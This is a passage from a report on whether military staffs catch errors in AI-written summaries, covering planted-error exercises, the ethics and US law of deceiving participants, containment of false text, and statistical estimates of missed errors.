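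An easier check requires no planted errors. Hospitals already log how much doctors change AI drafts in ordinary work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that doctors left 15 per cent of 960 drafts unedited, and that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 per cent for one doctor to 69.3 per cent for another. A headquarters could similarly log how often officers open the source behind an AI-written statement, first in an ordinary month and then during an exercise. If they open 5 per cent of sources in the ordinary month and 25 per cent in the exercise, the exercise's catch rate is almost certainly too high. If the two rates were similar, that wouldn't prove that officers read the sources with equal care, but it would remove one strong reason to doubt the exercise's result.

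## Is it right and safe to deceive a staff?

Organisers of a planted-error test can deceive officers to different degrees. They can announce that some AI outputs over the next six months will contain planted errors, without saying which ones. They can plant errors without telling anyone, while being honest about everything else. Or they can lie about the purpose of the event, for example by saying that it tests a new radio network when it really tests whether officers check AI summaries.

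### Why keep the plants secret?

The main argument for secrecy is that staffs get no warning of false AI outputs in real operations. Students in Skitka's study followed fewer false cues after a briefing on over-reliance, so a staff that knows false outputs have been planted may check more carefully than it normally would. Its commander could then trust the staff too much in a war. On this view, telling 50 officers about the test could endanger far more people later.

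Supporters of secrecy can also point out that exercises are already full of deception. The simulated enemy hides its reserves, and the Pentagon's red teams sometimes broke into a command's network long before an exercise began. Officers aren't generally thought to have a right to know in advance where the enemy will feint.

Officers expect an enemy to deceive them, but a planted output reaches them through a tool that their own command told them to use. If they learn that exercise control secretly altered the output, they may wonder what else their superiors have altered. A general warning, months in advance, that exercises may include false outputs largely avoids this problem. It probably affects behaviour less than a briefing on the morning of the exercise, because officers have time to forget it, but nobody has measured how much less.

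Lying about the exercise's purpose is the hardest deception to justify. Officers who think they are in an ordinary planning exercise have no particular reason to suspect the summaries, so the story about the radio network adds little surprise, and they will remember that a superior lied to them directly.

### Soldiers who thought they were in danger

In the 1950s, the US Army went much further to get realistic behaviour. Researchers at an Army-funded office at George Washington University wanted to know why trained soldiers perform badly under the stress of battle. They began with ordinary simulations, in which soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet up while explosions went off and live rounds passed overhead. Most of the soldiers reported excitement and enjoyment. Berkun, Bialek and colleagues (1959) concluded in *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* that soldiers generally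 don't believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat.

The researchers therefore staged accidents. They told soldiers on an aircraft that it would have to crash-land. They told others, alone at remote posts, that they were in danger from a forest fire, radioactive material or stray artillery shells. In the artillery version, hidden charges of TNT exploded nearby while the soldier's radio appeared to fail, and rescue seemed to depend on repairing it. Ten of the 29 soldiers ran away. The comparison groups had to repair the same radio for less alarming reasons, and none of their 40 soldiers ran away. These figures exclude ten soldiers who realised that the situation was staged.

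Another version used guilt instead of fear. A soldier connected some wires, threw a switch and heard an explosion. A voice on an intercom then reported that someone was badly hurt and asked whether the soldier had done the wiring right. The only telephone didn't work. The 28 soldiers who went through this were slower to start repairing the telephone than soldiers who thought they were taking a test. One of them became convinced that the messages were for somebody else and did nothing.

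The researchers did not ask for volunteers, because the method depended on surprise and volunteers might not have behaved like other soldiers. As precautions, they chose soldiers in the Army's top two categories of mental and physical fitness, watched or listened to them throughout and kept medical help nearby. A psychologist explained the deception as soon as it ended, and interviewers saw the soldiers again a week or two later. After the artillery experiment, the interviewers found no lasting ill effects, and the soldiers felt positive about taking part.

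That reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because the people who looked for harm had also designed the deception, and a soldier might not feel free to complain to researchers working for the Army. A follow-up after a week or two would also miss slower effects, such as a soldier distrusting an officer's warning a year later. *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) is a later, fuller account of the work, which was meant to arouse fear of death or injury.

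The 1950s experiments give some support to the case for secrecy, since the staged accidents changed behaviour in ways that the noise and rope bridges had not. But the staged accidents worked by exploiting the soldiers' confidence that the Army would keep them safe, and an army that does this often will lose that confidence. A false bridge limit in a simulated river crossing is much milder, because everyone knows no real tanks are involved. It would become more like the 1950s experiments if exercise control told the engineer that the error had reached a real convoy. Organisers can avoid that by never planting false information about danger to real people.

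### Consent, embarrassment and trust

An officer who has orders to attend an exercise can't walk out when the AI summaries turn out to be false. Asking for volunteers doesn't fully solve this, because a captain may find it hard to refuse a request from a colonel. Defenders of planting can reply that commanders have always decided how their staffs train, and that officers accept frequent tests of their judgement as part of the job. This is a good reply when the purpose is to train that staff, but a weaker one when it is to collect data for a research paper or help a company sell software.

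The test may also humiliate officers. The brigade engineer who missed the bridge limit, for example, may have to hear about it in front of 40 colleagues. Officers already face criticism of their own decisions in the discussions after exercises, but a planted-error test adds a mistake that somebody designed for them to make. Organisers can reduce the embarrassment by discussing how the false statement passed through the headquarters without naming the person who should have stopped it.

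Medical teachers have had a similar argument. In 2013 Calhoun, Boone and colleagues described in *Simulation in Healthcare* a simulated crisis in which experienced clinicians receive a wrong order, and the simulated patient may die if nobody challenges it. The exercise teaches people to question authority, which is hard to practise if they know the order is wrong. But Calhoun and colleagues recognised that misleading clinicians and letting the patient die raised questions about ethics and psychological safety, and they discussed how a debriefing could help.

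One answer from medical simulation is to agree on the rules in advance. In 2014 Rudolph, Raemer and Simon recommended that teachers openly acknowledge a simulation's limits, ask participants to act as if it were real, and commit to treating them with respect. A headquarters could make a similar agreement before an exercise. Officers would accept that any source, including their own tools, might mislead them, and exercise control would promise to reveal everything at the end.

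The content of a plant matters too, as organisations have learned from simulated phishing. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent employees an email that promised a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people fell for it and learned that they had failed a security test. GoDaddy apologised after public criticism. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a simulated phishing email about a case of Ebola on campus. It also apologised, and acknowledged that the message had caused needless panic and could undermine trust in public health announcements.

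Test designers have little to gain from planting false outputs about pay, families, real casualties or misconduct by a real colleague. A language model's errors aren't designed to hurt anyone, and a wrong unit name or load limit can be just as hard to catch as a false casualty list with a friend's name on it. The case for emotional lures is stronger in phishing tests, where defenders argue that criminals don't spare people's feelings. In the Californian hospital study, the message about vacation policy got far more clicks than the one about a password, so a company that avoids every emotional subject may underestimate its risk.

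### When does US law treat it as research?

Which Pentagon rules apply depends mainly on what the event is for. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), or 32 CFR 219, covers human research that the Defense Department conducts or supports. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". That excludes an exercise that only trains the staff taking part, but almost certainly includes a trial in 66 headquarters to find out whether a checklist helps staffs in general, even if every participant also learns something.

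The Pentagon adds its own requirements in DoD Instruction 3216.02. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, which the university revised in December 2025, summarises the version with changes effective from 25 July 2025. The exclusions there would cover several kinds of planted-error test:

| Event | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A commander plants errors to train the command's own staff | Training, outside the research rules |
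| A test office checks whether an AI tool works for typical users under realistic combat conditions | Operational testing, excluded if it meets the legal definition |
| Officials measure how well an AI programme performs, solely for those who run or oversee it | Programme evaluation, excluded |
| Researchers compare two ways of checking AI text to learn which works better in general | Human-subjects research |

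The regulation also excludes "authorized operational activities" in support of defence or intelligence missions, and lets each agency decide which activities qualify. Temple University's *Additional Criteria DOD* (2025), a worksheet for reviewers, repeats the exclusion. This gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion, but when department heads decide whether the regulation covers an activity, they must follow the principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics that includes respect for people's choices.

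An exercise director can't decide alone whether a doubtful case counts as human-subjects research. If the Pentagon conducts the work, only its designated research-protection officials can determine that it doesn't count or that an exemption applies. Organisers should ask them before the exercise, because a review board can't approve consent retroactively.

Under this distinction, if two headquarters received the same false summary on the same day, one for training and the other for research, only the second would get the protections for research participants. An officer who misses the false summary feels just as foolish in training as in research, and a commander who runs a training event can still adopt most of those protections voluntarily.

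A related option is to run the exercise as training and study the records later. The regulation exempts some research that reuses existing information, for instance when researchers record nothing that identifies people and don't contact them. The exemption makes sense for old exercise logs. But if researchers helped choose which false outputs to plant to answer a research question, the study began with the exercise, and calling it training would just be a way to avoid asking for consent.

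### What researchers would have to tell officers

The simplest option for a research study is an exemption for brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree to take part. If researchers deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose, the participants must have agreed beforehand to be unaware of it or misled about it. A general notice could meet this condition if officers can really refuse. SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), from a federal advisory committee on research protections, explains that the exemption requires this agreement out of respect for people's autonomy.

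The exemption covers only brief interventions, so a half-hour vignette would fit it better than a five-day exercise. The researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find the experience offensive or embarrassing. They must either protect participants' identities, show that disclosure wouldn't damage anyone's career or reputation, or get a limited review of how they will protect privacy. Another exemption, for normal educational practices, has no condition about deception. It might cover a comparison of teaching methods at a staff college, but the researchers would have to argue that giving students secretly falsified summaries is a normal educational practice.

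Unless the study is exempt, an institutional review board has to approve it. The board has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone whose main concerns aren't scientific. Researchers normally tell participants the study's purpose, procedures and risks, and that they can refuse or leave without penalty.

The board can let researchers withhold some of this information if four conditions hold for a study like this:

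1. The study involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably do it otherwise.
3. Withholding the information won't harm participants' rights or welfare.
4. Participants receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

If researchers use information that identifies people, they must also meet a fifth condition, which is that they could not do the study without it. The fourth condition is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a debriefing.

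Military-funded research faces a stricter limit. Michigan State University explains that section 980 of Title 10 of the US Code requires experimental subjects in non-exempt research to give informed consent in advance. The law applies when researchers intervene mainly to get data on the intervention's effect, as they would in a planted-error trial. In a minimal-risk study, a board can waive some details of consent, but participation must still be completely voluntary and officers must know the risks. The Pentagon can waive advance consent only for research on medical products that may directly benefit the participant. A board might therefore let researchers hide which sentences are false, and perhaps that any are, but it couldn't let them hide that officers are in a study they may refuse. Most of the 1950s experiments would not meet this requirement.

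Several rules deal with pressure from superiors. Superiors may not influence subordinates to take part, and they may not be in the room when researchers recruit participants or ask for consent. If the study carries more than minimal risk and recruits people in groups, an independent ombudsperson must attend the recruitment and check that recruiters describe participation as voluntary. The consent form must mention any risk to security clearances or privileged duties. Researchers also need the command's approval, but a commander who approves the study may not help recruit for it.

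It is still unclear how one officer can refuse to take part when the whole staff reads the same summary. The officer could attend, and observers could leave their actions out of the data. But the officer would still read the false text, and the staff's catch rate would be incomplete if that officer caught it. Separate vignettes avoid this problem because people who decline can do something else. For full exercises, researchers could ask staffs for consent months ahead and use only those whose members all agree, though such staffs might be unusually confident.

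### Should anyone lose a promotion over a plant?

Using the scores to punish or rank officers would be unreliable and unfair. With ten plants, luck could account for most of the difference between two officers' scores. An officer named in the "expected catcher" column also has more chances to fail than a colleague whose subject had no plants.

The army can't ignore an officer who repeatedly passes on false intelligence, but a commander doesn't need planted errors to deal with that. The officer's ordinary work supplies evidence about real errors over a longer period. Exercise results can prompt a private conversation or extra practice, much as Hunter and colleagues recommend a warning before anything stronger. Punishment could also make the results worse, because an officer who expects a bad report may quietly fix an error instead of warning everyone who received it, or may flag every sentence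 to be safe.

Researchers can't honestly promise participants that nobody in the Defense Department will see their records, because consent forms for the department's research must state that its representatives can review them. The safest approach is to record roles instead of names and to destroy the list matching the two once the debriefing is over. This may not be enough in a small headquarters, where a role such as brigade engineer is enough to identify someone.

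The law can also help keep measurement separate from discipline. Michigan State University describes a 2002 law that lets Pentagon components collect data under a pledge to use it only for statistics. They then can't disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the person's consent. A pledge with legal force would do more to encourage honest behaviour from staffs than a general's assurance at the opening briefing.

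Ranking whole headquarters is more defensible, but it has similar dangers. A brigade that fears coming last may rehearse for the planted outputs or ask colleagues what was planted last month. If organisers sent each command its results in confidence, as the Pentagon's cyber assessors did, staffs could learn from their misses without being publicly ranked.

### An attack that existed only on tape

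False information from a test can also reach people outside it and cause harm. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Bomber crews went on alert and fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could command forces in a nuclear war.

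NORAD's live warning computers showed a missile attack that wasn't happening, because data from a simulated attack had got into them. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites that would have detected a real launch, and none had seen anything. The alarm lasted about six minutes. NORAD later built a separate facility to test software away from the working system.

The simulated attack in this incident looked real because its designers had made it for realistic practice, and a good plant is convincing for the same reason. The officers could disprove the attack because the sensors were independent of the faulty computers. But if exercise control had altered the engineers' report to match a false bridge limit, and that limit leaked into a working headquarters, an officer who checked the source would find the same false number.

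### "This is not a drill"

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It ended with the words "This is not a drill." The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US emergency alerts, found that the alert had begun as an unannounced drill at the state's emergency management agency.

A night-shift supervisor had decided to test the staff during the shift change. The incoming day supervisor knew about a drill but misunderstood who would take part, so nobody was properly supervising the day shift. The night supervisor phoned the staff, pretending to be from US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill".

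Others in the room understood it was a drill. One officer later said they heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believed the threat was real. This officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm it. The software let one person send the alert alone, and it showed the same confirmation question for tests and real warnings.

The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to people's phones. An organisation that had prepared for a false alarm could probably have sent one in a few minutes. Organisers of a planted-error test need to write the correction for each error before they plant it, because a control team busy running the exercise is likely to write a poor one.

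Military exercise messages normally carry the word "exercise", and organisers should put it on every page the staff receives. This doesn't spoil the test, because true and false summaries carry the same label. But someone who copies one sentence into an email leaves out the label. People can also miss a label that is there, as the officer in the Hawaii drill did even though the recording had the word at both ends.

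### Keeping false text inside the exercise

The strongest protection is to run the exercise on a separate system. Exercise computers should have no connection that could carry a false summary to a working headquarters, and officers shouldn't be able to forward exercise messages to their normal accounts. Hunter and colleagues already exclude drills in live military work, and a separate system makes it hard to break that rule by accident.

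Technical isolation isn't enough if the exercise involves real equipment. A false load limit for a real bridge, for example, could kill a tank crew that drives over it. Organisers should restrict plants to simulated forces and keep them out of anything that affects live ammunition, actual flights, medical care or road safety. They should also use fictional places such as Orre where possible, because an officer who half remembers a false figure for a real bridge could use it in a real plan two years later.

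Exercise control then needs a register of plants. An entry for the Orre bridge might look like this at the end of the exercise:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| False statement | The bridge at Orre can carry 70 tonnes |
| Correct statement | The limit is 40 tonnes |
| First appearance | 0600 intelligence summary |
| Known copies | Planners' estimate, 0820; slide 4 of the 1300 briefing; draft order, 1540 |
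| Authority to withdraw it | Duty controller or safety officer |
| Correction | Sent to all recipients at 1815; receipt confirmed by 1840 |

Someone outside the tested staff must be able to open this register at any hour. In Hawaii, the one person who fully understood the plan was also playing a part in the drill. A safety officer with no role in the scenario would be less likely to become absorbed in it. At least one senior leader above the staff should also approve the plants in advance, so that no exercise planner can decide alone to deceive a headquarters.

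The exercise also needs a stop signal that anyone can give. British and Canadian troops use the phrase "no duff" to mark a real emergency during an exercise. If a soldier is injured or the headquarters has to deal with a real flood, everyone must know that the next message is true. Exercise control should then withdraw all the plants at once, including those the staff hasn't found. It should practise and time this beforehand. If the controllers need an hour to locate every copy of the planted bridge limit, there are too many plants or the records are too poor.

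Finding copies of a false output is difficult because people rarely repeat a sentence exactly. A planner may turn "70 tonnes" into "suitable for all our vehicles", and a briefer may draw an arrow across the river. A search for the number 70 would find neither. Controllers therefore need to ask recipients what they did with the information, and to trace decisions based on it as well as repetitions of its wording.

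### What the software remembers

AI tools can preserve a false statement after people have corrected it. Many tools search an index of documents before answering a question. If the altered summary stays in that index, the model may cite it a month later. Some tools also save notes about earlier conversations or keep copies of recent answers to reuse. The earlier summaries that instructors gave the model at the US Army's staff college carried the same risk.

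Deleting the original file may not remove any of these copies. The index may hold the text in small pieces, along with lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A saved note may contain only a paraphrase. Technicians would have to delete the file, rebuild the index, clear saved conversations and stored answers, and then ask the tool about the bridge in several ways. Correct answers would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that every copy is gone.

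Replacing the whole system after the exercise is easier than removing each false output from it. Organisers can save a clean copy of the software and its documents beforehand and restore it afterwards. Analysts can keep the exercise version on a locked system, with a warning on every file. Nobody should use the exercise conversations to train a future model, because removing a false statement from a trained model is much harder than deleting a document.

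### Staffs that stop trusting a good tool

A test can also do harm by making a staff trust AI too little. Hunter and colleagues call people under-reliant when they fail to use AI advice that is better than their own judgment. An intelligence officer who caught three false summaries might go back to writing every summary by hand, take four hours longer and make more mistakes than the model would have. Skitka's students did better with their imperfect aid than without it, so giving up a flawed tool can make performance worse.

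People may be especially quick to give up on software. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

In a planted-error test, distrust of the tool would rest partly on evidence that the organisers made up. Suppose officers read 600 statements, of which 120 contain planted errors, and the model fabricates about one sentence in 68 of the rest, the rate that Asgari and colleagues found. Only seven of the roughly 127 false statements would be the model's own. Someone who didn't know that the others were planted could reasonably conclude that the tool gets more than one statement in five wrong.

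The debriefing should show officers the original text beside each planted error, make clear that a person made the change, and report how often the unaltered model was wrong. It should also cover the correct statements that the staff rejected and how much time they lost by doing so.

Telling officers afterward that an output was planted may not undo its effect on them. In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students invented scores on a test of whether they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after the students learned that the scores were meaningless, the scores still partly influenced their opinions of their own ability. A debriefing that also explained how such impressions survive worked much better. Officers may likewise keep a low opinion of the tool, or of themselves, unless someone warns them that this can happen.

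Officers may also benefit from practice with the unaltered model. After the debriefing, they could spend an hour deciding which statements in a new set of summaries to use and which to check, with immediate feedback. Organisers could compare how often officers open the tool and its sources in the month before the exercise and the month after. It would be a good sign if officers opened the sources more often and used the tool as much as before. If use of the tool falls by half while its accuracy hasn't changed, the organisers should compare that staff with one that received no planted errors, because a busy month or a software update could also explain the fall.

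## What can the results prove about a staff or a model?

People will want to draw different conclusions from the same exercise scores. The brigade commander wants to know what went wrong at Orre. An official in the capital may have to decide whether 50 headquarters can use the model in a war. One exercise can provide most of the commander's answer, but the official needs much more evidence.

### Four claims

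| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is one exercise enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This staff missed this error | A confirmed plant, contrary evidence within reach, and a record of what the staff did | Yes |
| One way of checking beats another under these conditions | The same plants for both groups, chance deciding who uses which method, and about 66 staffs (20 to 26 if each can try both) | No |
| Staffs of this kind catch a given share of the model's errors | Typical staffs, realistic plants and working conditions, and about 35 staffs for an estimate within 10 percentage points | No |
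| Operations will be safe with this model | Everything the third claim needs, plus the model's error rate, the volume of work and the harm that missed errors do | No |

A single exercise can establish that the staff missed the false bridge limit. If the logs show that nobody opened the engineers' report, the commander can decide who must check bridge limits next time. But one miss doesn't show that the staff usually misses such errors.

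Comparing two checking procedures takes many more staffs but depends less on realism. If the exercise makes everyone unusually alert, both catch rates go up and the gap between them may stay about the same, though not always. For example, a checklist that works by making officers suspicious could add little in an exercise where they already suspect a test, and much more in a real headquarters.

An army can't reliably claim that staffs catch a given share of errors if something inflates the measured share. For example, headquarters that volunteer for the test may be better at checking than those that decline. Testing more staffs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix this kind of bias.

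Neither a staff's catch rate nor a model's score on a technical test can show on its own that operations will be safe. The US think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Somebody also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, which no exercise can do.

### How many errors would get through?

Suppose a model makes 2 serious errors in every 100 products, such as summaries and estimates, and staffs catch 60 per cent of them. At 500 products a day:

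- Errors that get through = products × errors per product × (1 − catch rate) = 500 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 4 a day

That is 0.8 errors per 100 products. If the 60 per cent catch rate comes from 20 plants split among four staffs, the true rate could be from 32 to 82 per cent, and about 2 to 7 errors would get through each day.

This range assumes that the plants resemble the model's own errors. Suppose half the plants were wrong numbers and half were omissions, and staffs caught 80 per cent of the wrong numbers but 40 per cent of the omissions. If four-fifths of the model's serious errors are omissions and the rest are wrong numbers, staffs will catch only 48 per cent of all its serious errors, and about five a day will get through. An analyst can correct for this by weighting the catch rate for each type of error by how often the model makes it, but only after somebody has counted the model's errors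 by type.

The range also treats the model's error rate as known. If experts found 6 serious errors in 300 products, the true rate could be between 0.9 and 4.3 per 100. With a 60 per cent catch rate, the staff could then miss between 2 and 9 errors a day from this uncertainty alone. Combining the worst ends of both ranges gives about 15, though both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once. Experts can narrow the error-rate range by checking more of the model's output, which takes no training time from any staff.

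The last assumption is that errors are independent. An average of four a day would then mean that nearly every day has at least one. But a single outdated report could put the same mistake into many products. If 40 errors get through on one day in ten and none on the other nine, the average is still four. That one day could do more damage than ten days with four errors each, because 40 products that repeat the same false bridge limit seem to confirm each other.

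An official should also ask what would happen without the model. Suppose officers working by hand write 200 products a day with 3 serious errors per 100, and their colleagues catch half. Three errors a day get through, fewer than the four with AI, but the rate is higher, at 1.5 per 100 products compared with 0.8. Which comparison matters depends on whether the headquarters needs the extra 300 products a day.

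### When the model changes

A staff's catch rate applies to the model it used in the exercise. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026, Pentagon officials announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT to a chatbot portal that already had Google's Gemini. An exercise run with Gemini that spring wouldn't show how well officers catch ChatGPT's errors.

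The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid changes to systems among the reasons evaluators struggle to generalise from particular tests.

A new version can change both the number of errors and how carefully people look for them. This invented example starts from the earlier calculation and halves the model's error rate:

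| Situation | Serious errors per 100 products | Catch rate | Products a day | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 60% | 500 | 4 |
| New model, same habits | 1 | 60% | 500 | 2 |
| New model, less checking | 1 | 30% | 500 | 3.5 |
| New model, less checking, more use | 1 | 30% | 1,000 | 7 |

If the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, most of the benefit of the better model disappears. If the staff also trusts the model with twice as much work, more errors get through than before. The size of these changes is a guess, but the direction fits the experiments on rare targets and reliable machines. The catch rate could also fall without any change in the staff's habits, because a better model may stop making obvious errors but still make subtle ones.

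A staff's habits probably change more slowly than its software, so a test right after an update would mostly measure how officers checked the old model. Experts could count the new model's errors immediately, but testing the staff would be more informative after officers had used the new version for a few months.

### What official guidance requires

No public US, UK or NATO guidance appears to require armed forces to measure how often staffs catch a language model's errors. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, comes closest. It requires testers to evaluate, among other things, users' ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". A planted-error test would measure one form of that ability.

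The manual also requires a strategy for evaluating how people and machines work together. Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, and the manual lists hallucinations among its examples. But it sets no minimum catch rate, and it explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for such systems mature.

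The Department of Defense guidebook calls for tests of human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", which roughly means that users rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. It leaves the problems specific to testing generative AI to later editions. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no newer guide to AI testing through April 2026.

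A recent law gives the Pentagon a chance to fill this gap. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders a Pentagon team to finish, by 1 June 2027, a standard framework for assessing AI models. The department must then use it to assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A planning chatbot could qualify as major if it had at least 500 users a year and its compromise would seriously harm operations or people.

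The law lists performance standards and testing procedures for models among the framework's contents. The list doesn't cover whether users catch errors, but the team may add other elements. The same defence act gives intelligence agencies separate duties, including setting risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, according to Lawfare.

The Pentagon may find it hard to carry out even the existing rules. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US government's audit office, says the department's January strategy prioritizes speed. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

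Britain's main directive is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence* lists duties to make sure that systems work reliably within defined conditions and to monitor their performance continuously. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, adds that personnel involved with AI must be suitably qualified. None of these duties would by itself produce a catch rate, since a qualified officer can still miss a false weight limit for a bridge. According to *Supporting Resources*, the directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, isn't publicly available, so outsiders can't check whether it requires more.

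NATO's revised AI strategy is less specific. It says accountability in human-machine teaming deserves attention, and it treats an alliance-wide system for testing AI as something still to build. NATO's principles call for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to detect unintended consequences. Project leaders periodically assess their own compliance, and NATO's plan refers to a certification standard that will apply "once issued". A project leader could complete this assessment without testing whether anyone notices a false output.

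### Should approval depend on the test?

Officials say they can accept a fallible model because people will check what it writes. If approval depends on that check, officials should have evidence that it works, which is the case for making the test a condition of approval. An army likewise tests a truck's brakes before soldiers drive it, rather than relying on the driver's confidence.

Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, recommend regular certification of units that use AI to support decisions, and examinations for operators involved in lethal operations. They also want units to document the AI's flaws and users' mistakes. A planted-error test could provide some of the evidence for certifying a unit, and the documented mistakes could suggest realistic errors to plant.

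A requirement would also help to overcome commanders' reluctance to give up training time, though they restricted the Pentagon's cyber-attacks even in assessments that Congress had ordered. Those assessments seem to have been worth repeating. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2023 that commands almost always improved in later assessments, and it credited the recommendations that followed each one. But DOT&E was judging its own programme, and fixing a network may be easier than changing how people read.

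Opponents can reply that a pass would give false assurance, as mild cyber exercises did. Suppose a staff has to catch 12 of 20 plants to pass. A staff with a true catch rate of 50 per cent would pass about a quarter of the time by luck. If it could try three times with new plants, its chance of passing at least once would be 58 per cent. A staff with a true rate of 70 per cent would fail its first attempt about 11 per cent of the time. These figures treat each plant as independent, and wrong passes and wrong failures would be more common if they weren't. After a lucky pass, an official who saw only the word "passed" might approve a riskier use of the model.

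Staffs would also train for the test. If headquarters learned that the planted errors were usually wrong numbers, officers would check every number and neglect omissions. Programme managers who wanted approval would have a reason to prefer errors that were easy to catch. Having outsiders write new errors for each test and keep them secret could reduce these problems. The Department of Defense manual similarly requires testers of AI models to keep some test data from the developers. Counting false alarms would also help. Even with both measures, a staff could still check more carefully than usual during test week.

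The objection about blame is harder to answer. Once a headquarters has a certificate for catching errors, its superiors and the model's supplier can blame the staff for every error they miss. The supplier then has less reason to improve the model. In the earlier calculation, four errors a day get through. The supplier could halve that by reducing the model's error rate from 2 to 1 per 100, if staffs checked as well as before. The army could get the same result by raising the catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent, but it would have to do so in every headquarters and keep retraining as officers moved on. The phishing trials give little reason to expect training to achieve this.

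Testing 35 staffs would also take three and a half years at ten suitable exercises a year. If the tool helps staffs plan faster or make fewer mistakes, waiting that long could lead to avoidable deaths.

These objections are stronger against a pass mark than against the test itself. A better rule would require a planted-error test before wide use of the model and give the approving official the full results, including the margin of error. It would also set a separate limit on the model's own error rate, so that a supplier couldn't use a vigilant staff to excuse a poor model. Such a rule would still take training time and leave a lot to the official's judgement, but without any test the official would have to guess the catch rate.

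### Comparing exercises with real work

Nobody appears to have checked whether results from exercises with planted AI errors match what happens in daily work. Airports have made a similar check by comparing screeners' scores on fakes with their results in covert tests using real items. In a headquarters, researchers could instead search past work for errors that nobody planted and see which ones the staff had caught.

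Suppose 40 headquarters use the same model every day. A study could work like this:

1. Each headquarters keeps the model's drafts, the source documents and the final products for three months.
2. Researchers pick 250 drafts at random from each headquarters. Picking only those that led to trouble would leave out most of the errors that people caught.
3. Two auditors separately compare each draft with its sources, without seeing what the staff changed.
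4. Other researchers look up what the staff did about each serious error before releasing the product, using the same rules for a catch as in the exercise.
5. Each staff then takes part in an exercise with five plants and the same version of the model.

The audit covers work from before the exercise because the planted errors could change how officers check afterwards. An auditor who finds an error that could still do harm has to tell the headquarters at once.

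At 2 serious errors per 100 drafts, the 10,000 drafts would contain about 200 errors, or five per headquarters. If two auditors each spent half an hour on every draft, the audit would take 10,000 hours, a year's work for five or six people.

The auditors would miss some errors too, but comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many. Suppose the first finds 160 errors and the second finds 140, with 112 on both lists. The first auditor found 112 of the second's 140, or 80 per cent. If the first also found 80 per cent of all the errors, there were 200 in total, and the two together missed 12. They probably missed more than that, because an error that is hard for one expert to spot is usually hard for another.

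If the study used 200 errors, and the earlier guess about how similar results are within a staff is right, it could estimate the average catch rate in daily work to within about 9 percentage points. If that rate were 40 per cent, against 60 per cent in the exercises, an official who relied on the exercises would expect four errors a day to get through when six actually would.

It would be much harder to show that the staffs that do best in exercises also do best in daily work. With only five plants and five organic errors per staff, luck would strongly affect both scores. Even if staffs' underlying abilities in the two settings matched perfectly, their scores would correlate at only about 0.56. If the underlying correlation were 0.5, the scores would correlate at about 0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 40 staffs. Using four times as many plants and audited drafts would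 raise the 0.28 to about 0.42, which the study would probably detect.

Headquarters would also need to have kept records of the errors that people caught. If a headquarters keeps only its final products, auditors can find only the errors that got through, so they can't calculate a catch rate. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, for three of the ten cases, respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs.

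An official could use the audited catch rate as long as the model stayed the same. The exercise would become useful when a new version arrived and staffs had not yet done three months of work with it to audit. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the study with at least one later model. If exercises overstated the catch rate by about 20 percentage points with both models, officials could cautiously subtract that amount from the next exercise's result. If the gap was 20 points with one model and 5 with the next, they would have to audit real work after every major update.
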